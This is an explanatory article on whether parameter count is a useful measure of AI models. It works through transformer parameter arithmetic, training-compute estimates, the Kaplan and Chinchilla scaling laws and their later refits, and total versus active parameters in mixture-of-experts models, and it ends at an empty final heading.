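# Is parameter count a useful measure for forecasting and regulating AI?

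## What a parameter count measures

The parameter count of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the number of adjustable values inside it. Developers first choose the model's pattern of arithmetic, and training then sets these values. GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI described in 2020, has about 175 billion of them. For years, parameter count was the most prominent measure of a model's size, and many people also took it as a measure of capability. Forecasters extrapolated from it, and it entered the debate over which models the law should cover.

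Large models of this kind are neural networks, made of many small units called neurons that pass numbers to one another. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds another number called a bias, and sends on the result after a simple adjustment. The weights and biases are the parameters, and the weights far outnumber the biases. People also use "weight" for any parameter, so an "open-weight model" is one whose parameters anyone can download. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) compares parameters to knobs that training turns. TechTarget's *AI parameters* points out that in an ordinary regression, the coefficient on labour hours might have a plain meaning, such as an hourly rate. A single parameter in a language model, by contrast, only strengthens or weakens one signal in a huge calculation, and an engineer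 who inspects it alone learns nothing about what the model does.

### Counting the parameters of a transformer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Given some text, GPT-3 assigns each of the 50,257 tokens in its fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next.

GPT-3 and most language models since use a design called the transformer. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. The length of that list, 12,288 in GPT-3, is the model's width. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, which have the same structure but different parameters. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model compares the finished list with its entry for every token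 in the vocabulary to get the probability that each token comes next.

Nearly all the parameters sit in the matrices (grids of numbers) that these two steps multiply by. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out how to count them. Attention needs four matrices. Three of them turn a token's list into a query, a key and a value, and the model matches the query against the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much of each value to mix in. The fourth converts the mixture back into the usual form. In the standard design each of these matrices has as many rows and columns as the model's width, which makes 4 × width² parameters. The feed-forward step needs one matrix that expands the list to four times its length and another that shrinks it again, which makes 8 × width². Adding the two and multiplying by the number of layers gives the usual formula:

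parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For GPT-3 this is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion. Most of the remaining parameters are embeddings, the lookup tables that supply each token's starting list of numbers. One table has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and another has a row for each position in the text the model can read at once (2,048 for GPT-3). The sums below use the dimensions that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives for GPT-3 and for the smallest model in the same family.

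| Part | Formula | GPT-3 Small (12 layers, width 768) | GPT-3 (96 layers, width 12,288) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 4 × layers × width² | 28.3 million | 58.0 billion |
| Feed-forward | 8 × layers × width² | 56.6 million | 116.0 billion |
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × width | 38.6 million | 0.62 billion |
| Position embeddings | 2,048 × width | 1.6 million | 0.03 billion |
| Total | | 125.1 million | 174.6 billion |

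Both totals match the published ones. The paper mostly rounds the larger model to 175 billion, and in a few places to 200 billion.

Embeddings make up 0.4% of GPT-3's parameters but almost a third of GPT-3 Small's, so whether to count them matters a good deal for small models. Kaplan and colleagues left them out. Performance seemed to depend on a model's number of layers as well as its size when embeddings were included, but models of different depths fell on a single curve without them.

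Conventions for counting parameters still differ. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. Mistral's documentation gives it 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and lists an image encoder of 1.6 billion parameters separately. The news report *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 52 billion active parameters. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that the higher figure includes the embedding and output layers. The nominal parameter count, meaning the total that a developer states, is usually rounded to "1 trillion" for this model, which omits 50 billion parameters, about as many as the model uses on a token.

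### Training and the arithmetic it takes

Before training, the parameters hold more or less random values. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages. At each token, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, and full confidence in the right token gives zero. After each batch of text, which for GPT-3 grew to 3.2 million tokens, the procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, and it is lower when the model predicts better. Researchers usually report it for text that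 they kept out of training. Scaling laws are formulas that predict this loss from a model's size, its training data or the computation used to train it.

Post-training is any training that comes after pretraining. It may use examples of the behaviour the developer wants, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training normally changes the values of the parameters but not their number.

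The unit for all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Training must then work backwards through the network to find out how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter. The backward pass needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results, and each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6:

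training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3, multiplying 6 FLOP per parameter per token by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about ten years to do that many.

The rule is an approximation. It omits the arithmetic that attention does when it compares tokens with one another, which involves no parameters. Brown and colleagues considered this safe because the omitted arithmetic was typically less than 10% of the total for the models they examined. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it adds at most 1.4% for GPT-3. But the omitted part grows with the length of the text. For a model of GPT-3's shape with ordinary attention, it would equal all the arithmetic done with parameters at a length of about 147,000 tokens, and Mistral Large 4 accepts a million. The rule is therefore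 most reliable for pretraining on short stretches of text.

The estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token also assumes that every token passes through every parameter. T5, an older model, uses half of its parameters to process the input and the other half to generate the output. Each token passes through only one half, so Brown and colleagues counted 3 FLOP per parameter per token for T5, compared with 6 for GPT-3.

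Since the formula multiplies size by data, two models can use the same amount of training compute and differ greatly in size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. Their training compute was 5.46 × 10²³ and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP, respectively. Ranking the two by parameters would put Gopher far ahead, even though they used nearly the same compute.

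### Why the number caught on

Parameter count is appealing partly because it is convenient. It is a whole number that follows from the model's layers and width, so a developer knows it before training starts. Loss and test scores are available only after training. A forecaster can therefore reason about the size of a model that nobody has built yet, and a legislator can set a threshold that a company can check in advance.

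Experiments also supported describing a model by its size alone. Kaplan and colleagues varied the depth and width of their networks while keeping the parameter count fixed, and found that this made little difference to performance. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. If depth and width hardly matter once the total is fixed, one number can describe the whole design. That result holds for transformers of one type, trained on the same text in much the same way, but people went on to use parameter count in a wider range of settings.

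Developers also published their counts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had more than a hundred times as many and could pick up tasks from a few examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion of GPT-3, reports that several participants expected much larger models to keep getting stronger. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of parameters, however, because the training text also grew, from 40 gigabytes to 570.

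Developers have since become less consistent about publishing parameter counts. Google DeepMind has not disclosed the size of its model Gemini 3, and Heaven (2026), in *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But whats a parameter?*, could report only guesses, ranging from one trillion to seven trillion. The research group Epoch AI keeps records on more than 3,700 models and estimates many of the missing figures. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, Epoch AI's 90% range is a factor of 3 either way for its confident entries, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones. Secrecy about size also makes training compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI prefers to calculate it by counting operations, which requires knowing the model's design and training data. Without those details, it relies on information about the hardware, the cost or the model's test scores.

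### What people want the number to stand for

People usually use a model's parameter count to estimate how much memory the model needs, how much computation it uses on each token, how complex what it has learned is, or how capable it is. All of these can change while the count stays fixed.

Parameter count most closely measures memory, because a computer must store every parameter. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in fewer bits, which is called quantization, reduces the memory needed without removing any parameters. Mistral offers Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, in an 8-bit format for a single server of Nvidia's H200 or B200 chips. A 4-bit format, which needs roughly half the memory, fits on a server of older H100 or A100 chips.

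Computation per token can be calculated from the parameter count alone only in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Such a model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to produce a token. Mistral Large 4 would need about 2.1 trillion FLOP per token if it were dense, but it has only 49 billion active parameters and so needs about 98 billion FLOP, less than a twentieth as much. The computation for a whole answer also depends on how many tokens the model generates to reach it, which users of Mistral Large 4 can influence by choosing a low, medium or high reasoning setting.

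The complexity of what a model has learned is much harder to measure. The parameter count limits how much a model can store, but indicates little about how much of that capacity training has used. GPT-3 had all 174.6 billion of its parameters before training began, when it had learned nothing. The count also doesn't show whether a trained model has learned general patterns or memorised examples. Our World in Data warns that a model with too many parameters may memorise its training data and then do poorly on anything new. Inspecting the parameters doesn't settle what a model has learned either. Most neurons seem to help represent several things at once, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* material, and researchers still largely cannot explain how particular abilities arise from particular parameter values.

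Most forecasters and lawmakers are interested in capability, which is the property least closely tied to parameter count. Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the company UST, told TechTarget that no serious professional judges a model by its number of parameters alone. That is a fair description of how people choose a model, but researchers who study scaling do treat the number as one of their main variables. They can do this because they hold the design and training method constant, which isn't possible when comparing two companies' products.

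Even a single model's results can vary without a change in its parameter count. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with between zero and about a hundred worked examples in its prompt, and more examples usually helped, although none of its parameters changed. Further training can improve results more. After previewing Mistral Large 4 in early October 2026, Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work done through the command line, rose from 28% to 41%, and it used 30% fewer output tokens. The higher score moved it from 12 points behind GLM-5.3, a rival open-weight model, to one point ahead, with the same 1.05 trillion parameters.

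## How loss depends on parameters and training data

In the early 2020s, developers used two scaling laws to help decide how large to make language models. Both relate the pretraining loss L to the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C. OpenAI's 2020 law implied that most extra compute should go towards adding parameters. It was replaced by DeepMind's 2022 law, known as the Chinchilla law after the model that tested it, which implied that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Researchers have been correcting the Chinchilla law since.

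### The 2020 law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving embeddings out of the count, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When text was plentiful and only the model's size held it back, the loss followed a power law:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

When training data is not a constraint, each doubling of the parameter count multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. For large models trained on limited text, loss followed a similar power law in the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095.

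Developers usually know their compute budget (C) in advance and have to decide how to split it between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Because C is about 6 × N × D, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens for the same budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grew as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Several developers then built ever larger models with roughly the same amount of text. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

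Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that their scaling law must eventually break down. Their recipe increases the amount of training text so slowly as compute grows that the predicted loss eventually falls below the lowest loss that amount of text would allow. They estimated that this happens near a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that transformers might reach their best possible performance around that point. Gopher's training compute was already within that range.

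### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues re-examined the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They also changed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally falls during a run. The 2020 experiments used one schedule, long enough for about 130 billion tokens, and took losses from partway through as the results for shorter runs. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this overstated the loss of short runs, so they matched the schedule to each run's length.

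They estimated the best split in three ways. In the first, they trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The losses formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. These methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for the growth of N with C. The third method fitted one formula to all the final losses:

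L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even a perfect reader can't be certain of the next word in a sentence, so adding parameters or text can't remove this part of the loss. The 2020 law has no such term, so its predicted loss falls to zero as models grow.

The size term, A / N^α, is the extra loss that a transformer with N parameters would have even after perfect training. Doubling N reduces this term by 21%. The data term, B / D^β, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Doubling D, the amount of training text, reduces this term by 18%.

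The best split follows from the formula. At the lowest loss for a given budget, adding 1% to the parameters and taking 1% from the text must leave the loss unchanged, which happens when

α × size term = β × data term

When C = 6ND, the N that minimizes loss for a given C grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The paper estimates this exponent at 0.46, close to the other two estimates. With an exponent of 0.50, ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times the parameters and text, so the best ratio stays roughly constant at about 20 tokens per parameter.

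As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of model size and training data. In a smaller experiment with tighter controls, they trained two models at 10²¹ FLOP with the same ratio of depth to width. One had 4.74 billion parameters, near the optimal size under the 2020 law, and the other had 2.80 billion, near the optimal size by their own estimate. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

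The law predicts only loss, and only for dense models at ordinary precision. It needs additional terms for mixture-of-experts models and for models with heavily compressed parameters. Forecasting test scores also requires relating loss to those scores.

### Three models under one formula

The formula lets us compare three very different designs. The first two use the parameter counts and amounts of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues list for Gopher and Chinchilla. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists slightly more text for Gopher, 325 billion tokens. The third design illustrates a small model with a very long training run.

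| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |

The largest model has the worst predicted loss. Its data term is almost five times its size term, so adding parameters would barely lower its loss. Even with infinitely many parameters, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.941, marginally worse than the 70-billion-parameter model's 1.937. The 8-billion-parameter model has a lower predicted loss than the largest model, which is 35 times its size, although it uses about 40% more training compute.

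These gaps look tiny because E makes up most of the loss. The gap between the first two models is 0.056, so the second assigns the correct next token about 6% more probability on average (geometric mean).

### The refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third method. They didn't have the original data, so they extracted it from a figure in the paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 240 usable runs, after they set aside five with very little text for their size. Their best fit was

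L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two faults. The published β of 0.28 was rounded from 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best constants, as the original team confirmed. This second fault also made the result look implausibly precise. The original paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

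The same three models look different under the refit:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

The 70-billion-parameter model still has the lowest loss, but the smallest model now has a slightly higher loss than the largest. Correcting only the rounding gives 1.97, 1.92 and 1.94, in the original order, so rounding didn't cause the reversal.

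Going from 280 billion parameters to 8 billion adds 0.12 to the loss under both sets of constants. Going from 300 billion tokens of training text to 15 trillion removes 0.17 under the published constants but only 0.10 under the refit. No run behind either fit used more than about 500 billion tokens, so the prediction for 15 trillion extends the curve thirtyfold. The refit's constants are also uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293 on the 2,085 in the data term. A gap of 0.02 between the smallest and largest models is too small to settle which model is better.

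The disagreement is larger for models further from the observed runs. An 8-billion-parameter model with unlimited text would reach a loss of 1.86 under the published constants, easily beating Chinchilla, but under the refit it would stop at 1.99 and never match Chinchilla. The small model also beats Chinchilla under the unrounded original constants. On a plot, those constants fit the observed runs almost as well as the refit does, although a statistical test clearly favours the refit. A formula can therefore fit the available runs well and still be wrong about a model far outside their range.

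The refit resolves one inconsistency. The original constants from the third method imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods and the model the team built. The refit implies about 20. But at 10²⁶ FLOP, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, so the best model for that much compute could have between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

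### How a counting convention changed a forecast

If compute grows ten-thousandfold, the best model size grows about 830-fold under the 2020 law (exponent 0.73) and 100-fold under the Chinchilla law (exponent 0.50). Starting from GPT-3, the two forecasts are about 145 trillion and 17.5 trillion parameters, roughly an eightfold difference.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of this gap to the embedding parameters, which the 2020 study left out and the Chinchilla study counted. If depth and width grow together, the number of parameters in the main matrices grows as the cube of the width, while the number in the embedding tables grows only in proportion to the width. Embeddings are therefore a negligible share of a large model, but they make up nearly all of the parameters in a very small one, so its total count grows only as the cube root of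 the non-embedding count.

If loss depends on total parameters, as in the Chinchilla formula, then for tiny models the size term shrinks with the non-embedding count at a rate of α/3 instead of α. Putting α/3 into β/(α+β), with the refit's constants, gives an exponent of 0.76 instead of 0.51 for optimal model size. A researcher who studied only small models and ignored embeddings would therefore overestimate how fast models should grow with compute.

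Pearce and Song simulated training runs from the Chinchilla law over the range of model sizes in the 2020 study. Counting only non-embedding parameters, they found that optimal model size grew with compute with an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used. They also trained five real models, each with fewer than 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues had left out embeddings because doing so made their curves line up better, but it made their extrapolation worse.

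In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found that counting explained only part of the discrepancy. They recreated the 2020 setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on two collections of web text, and made one correction at a time. They aimed to explain the exponent of 0.88 that the 2020 study measured directly, before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

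| Setup, with the changes made in turn | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recreation of the 2020 study | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the output layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.518 |

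The output layer compares the model's final list of numbers with every entry in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The learning rate rises gradually during warm-up, the first phase of training. In the 2020 setup, warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so smaller models reached their best training length before it ended. Matching the fall in learning rate to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought the mismatch was a main cause of the discrepancy.

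Counting therefore explains between a third and a half of the gap in these experiments. The experiments deserve more weight than the five tiny models because they used roughly a thousand times as much compute, but both studies found that the omission raised the exponent.

Some errors in counting parameters barely affect the estimated best ratio of training tokens to parameters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 Chinchilla models from their published dimensions. The standard formula disagreed with every reported count, by as much as 15.2%, yet the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used. Multiplying every count by the same factor leaves α almost unchanged, because A absorbs the difference. Adding a fixed number to every count, which is roughly what including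 embeddings does, changes small models' counts by a larger percentage than large models' counts. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied this number from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio changed as compute grew.

### Why developers train small models past the ratio

A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A dense model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it processes, so a developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model on more tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained to reduce the compute needed to run them.

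Kaplan and colleagues found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the size that minimises training compute could reach the same loss with only 20% more training compute. They also noted that smaller models make sense when running costs count. Porian and colleagues report that Sardana and Frankle later added expected use to the Chinchilla calculation, which shifted the best choice towards smaller models.

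Under the published Chinchilla constants, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 26 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly twice Chinchilla's training compute, to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. It would then use 16 billion FLOP to process each token instead of 140 billion, so the compute saved would exceed the extra training compute after about 5 trillion tokens of use. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up 16 gigabytes instead of 140. Under the refit, however, it could not match Chinchilla's loss however much data it was trained on, and the developer would have to accept a somewhat higher loss in exchange for these savings.

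Overtraining makes it harder to infer a model's training compute from its size. The 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example uses more training compute than the 280-billion-parameter one. A forecaster who knows only a future compute budget also can't use the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to predict the model's size, because the size depends partly on how much use the developer expects.

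### Newer versions of the law

The Chinchilla formula adds its size and data terms together, so the benefit of extra text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on 404 training runs from an earlier study and found that it fails. Increasing parameters and text together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They proposed adding a single exponent, k:

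L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. Any other value links the two terms, as the 2020 law did in a more restricted way. The old formula was accurate for balanced models but was off by several percent for models trained on far too little or far too much text for their size. The worked example compares models of these kinds with Chinchilla.

The new formula cut the average error by roughly half or more when Videau and colleagues extended either parameters or training data beyond the fitted runs. When they extended both at once, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on runs they trained themselves, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the earlier set. The choice of formula greatly affects the predicted model size. At the largest training budgets, the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to parameters differ by as much as 100-fold, which means up to a tenfold difference in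 parameters for the same compute.

Errors of a few percent in loss cause large errors in estimated compute. Under the refit, the part of the loss above E falls only as C^−0.178, even when developers split compute optimally between parameters and training data. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.16 above E, so a 1% error in that loss changes the estimated compute needed to reach it by a factor of about two.

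Whichever formula is used, different constants can fit the same training runs about equally well but predict different losses at larger scales. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla law to four published sets of training runs using the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training compute. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

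Part of this spread comes from poor fitting, because the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the smallest achievable. Better fitting doesn't always help, however. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose compute estimates differed 75-fold, even though both were within 1% of the best possible fit. They were looking for extremes, so a typical forecast should be off by less, but reporting only the best curve doesn't show how far off it could be.

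## Total and active parameters in mixture-of-experts models

For a dense model, the same parameter count N goes into both the Chinchilla law for loss and the formula for training compute. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model doesn't use most of its parameters on any given token, so one count can't serve both purposes. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), MoE designs have become standard in large language models. Developers now usually publish both total and active parameter counts for each model.

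### How a token passes through an MoE layer

An MoE transformer usually keeps ordinary attention and changes only the feed-forward step. It has several feed-forward networks per layer instead of one, called experts, and a small router that selects among them. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes an early open-weight example, Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each token.

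The router stores one list of numbers for each expert, as long as the model's width. To score an expert, it multiplies this list by the token's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs together:

output = sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the k chosen experts

Here x is the token's list, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is that expert's weight. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out the standard version, in which gᵢ is the exponential of the expert's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the chosen experts' scores. If four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2, the first gets a weight of 0.73, the second gets 0.27, and the other two don't run. As Raschka notes, routing normally happens token by token, so two tokens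 in the same sentence can go to different experts.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whichever other experts the router picks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has one shared expert and 384 others in each MoE layer, and its router picks six of the 384. These figures come from DeepSeek's model card, which AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF* reproduces.

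Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Only experts that receive tokens learn from them, so the rest would add to the parameter count but contribute almost nothing. Developers therefore often add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss. A common version multiplies each expert's share of tokens by the average probability the router gives that expert, adds up these products, and multiplies the total by the number of experts. With eight experts, the penalty is 1 if the load is even and 8 if the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1.

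### The two counts and what they determine

Total parameters include every expert. Active parameters include only those that one token passes through: the attention matrices, any shared experts and the k chosen experts. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, give formulas for both, leaving out embeddings:

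total ≈ layers × width² × (4 + 3 × experts / g)

active ≈ layers × width² × (4 + 3 × chosen experts / g)

The 4 stands for the attention matrices, as in the formula for dense models. Each expert has three matrices, one more than GPT-3's feed-forward step, because current models use a gated design. The number g is the model's width divided by an expert's width. One of the test models has 18 layers, a width of 1,024, g = 4 and 128 experts, of which 8 run. The brackets equal 100 for the total count and 10 for the active count, so the model has 1.89 billion total parameters and 189 million active ones. Doubling the number of experts to 256 would raise the total to 3.70 billion and leave the active count at 189 million. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) leaves the router's parameters out of its formulas because there are so few, about 2.4 million in this example.

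Sparsity is the number of experts divided by the number that run, which is 16 here. Some researchers instead use the percentage of experts that stay idle. Granularity describes how finely a layer divides its feed-forward parameters. Replacing 64 experts, 4 of them active, with 128 half-sized experts, 8 of them active, leaves the total and active parameter counts unchanged but raises the number of possible expert combinations from about 635,000 to 1.4 trillion. In Liew and colleagues' 18-layer model, this swap lowered the loss by about 1%, but dividing the experts further raised it slightly. Papers define granularity in opposite directions. The g above rises as experts get smaller, while the fraction used by Li, Rothermel and colleagues falls.

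Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active parameters, according to its published figures. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up 2,000 gigabytes, the same as a dense model with 1 trillion parameters, but it needs only about 64 billion FLOP per token, like a dense model with 32 billion.

The table gives the total and active parameter counts for some recent open-weight models. The figures for Mistral Large 4 come from Mistral's documentation, and the rest come from Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. The last column is the geometric mean of the two counts, which people use as a rough guide to quality.

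| Model | Total | Active | Active share | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 540 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 280 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 4.7% | 227 billion |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | 185 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% | 94 billion |
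| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% | 174 billion |
| Mellum2 Thinking (JetBrains) | 12 billion | 2.5 billion | 20.8% | 5.5 billion |

Raschka lists 75 MoE models, which use a median of 5.5% of their parameters for each token. Mixtral used about 13 billion of its 47 billion, or 28%. Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash have almost the same total number of parameters, but one does more than three times as much arithmetic per output token as the other.

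Even the active count isn't always one number. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash has 8 billion active parameters for input and 16 billion for output. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* explains that the tokens of a prompt pass through only the first half of the model's 40 layers, while each token of the answer needs all 40.

Estimates of training compute have to use the active parameter count. V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens. If each token passed through both halves, the usual formula gives 6 × 16 billion active parameters × 45 trillion tokens, or 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total of 552 billion parameters instead would give 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 35 times as much. An error that large could easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal compute threshold.

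### Serving costs lie between the two

An MoE model costs as much to run as a dense model with the same number of active parameters when arithmetic is the bottleneck. This is the case when a model reads a long prompt, because it can process all the tokens in parallel. The MoE model can cost more when it has to generate answers quickly. A group of chips serves many users at once, and their tokens go to different experts, so at each step the chips may have to read most of the experts from memory even though each token uses only a few.

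In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) calculate when arithmetic, rather than reading from memory, limits the speed of Qwen3-235B-A22B on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The model has 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters. Each chip can do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each expert would need to process at least 1,418 tokens at a time for arithmetic to become the bottleneck. Services that have to respond quickly typically give each expert a few hundred, so the chips spend most of their time loading parameters.

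Epoch AI estimated the resulting cost for GPT-4, assuming that the model has 1.8 trillion total and 275 billion active parameters. OpenAI has never published these figures. For reading prompts, such a model costs about as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters. For fast generation of short texts, Epoch AI estimated the equivalent at about 950 billion, based on memory traffic, the number of layers and communication between chips. How much each factor counts in that estimate is a judgement call. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a model that activates one parameter in eight costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size. A forecaster who infers size from a model's speed will therefore often learn more about its total parameter count than its active count.

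### The geometric-mean rule

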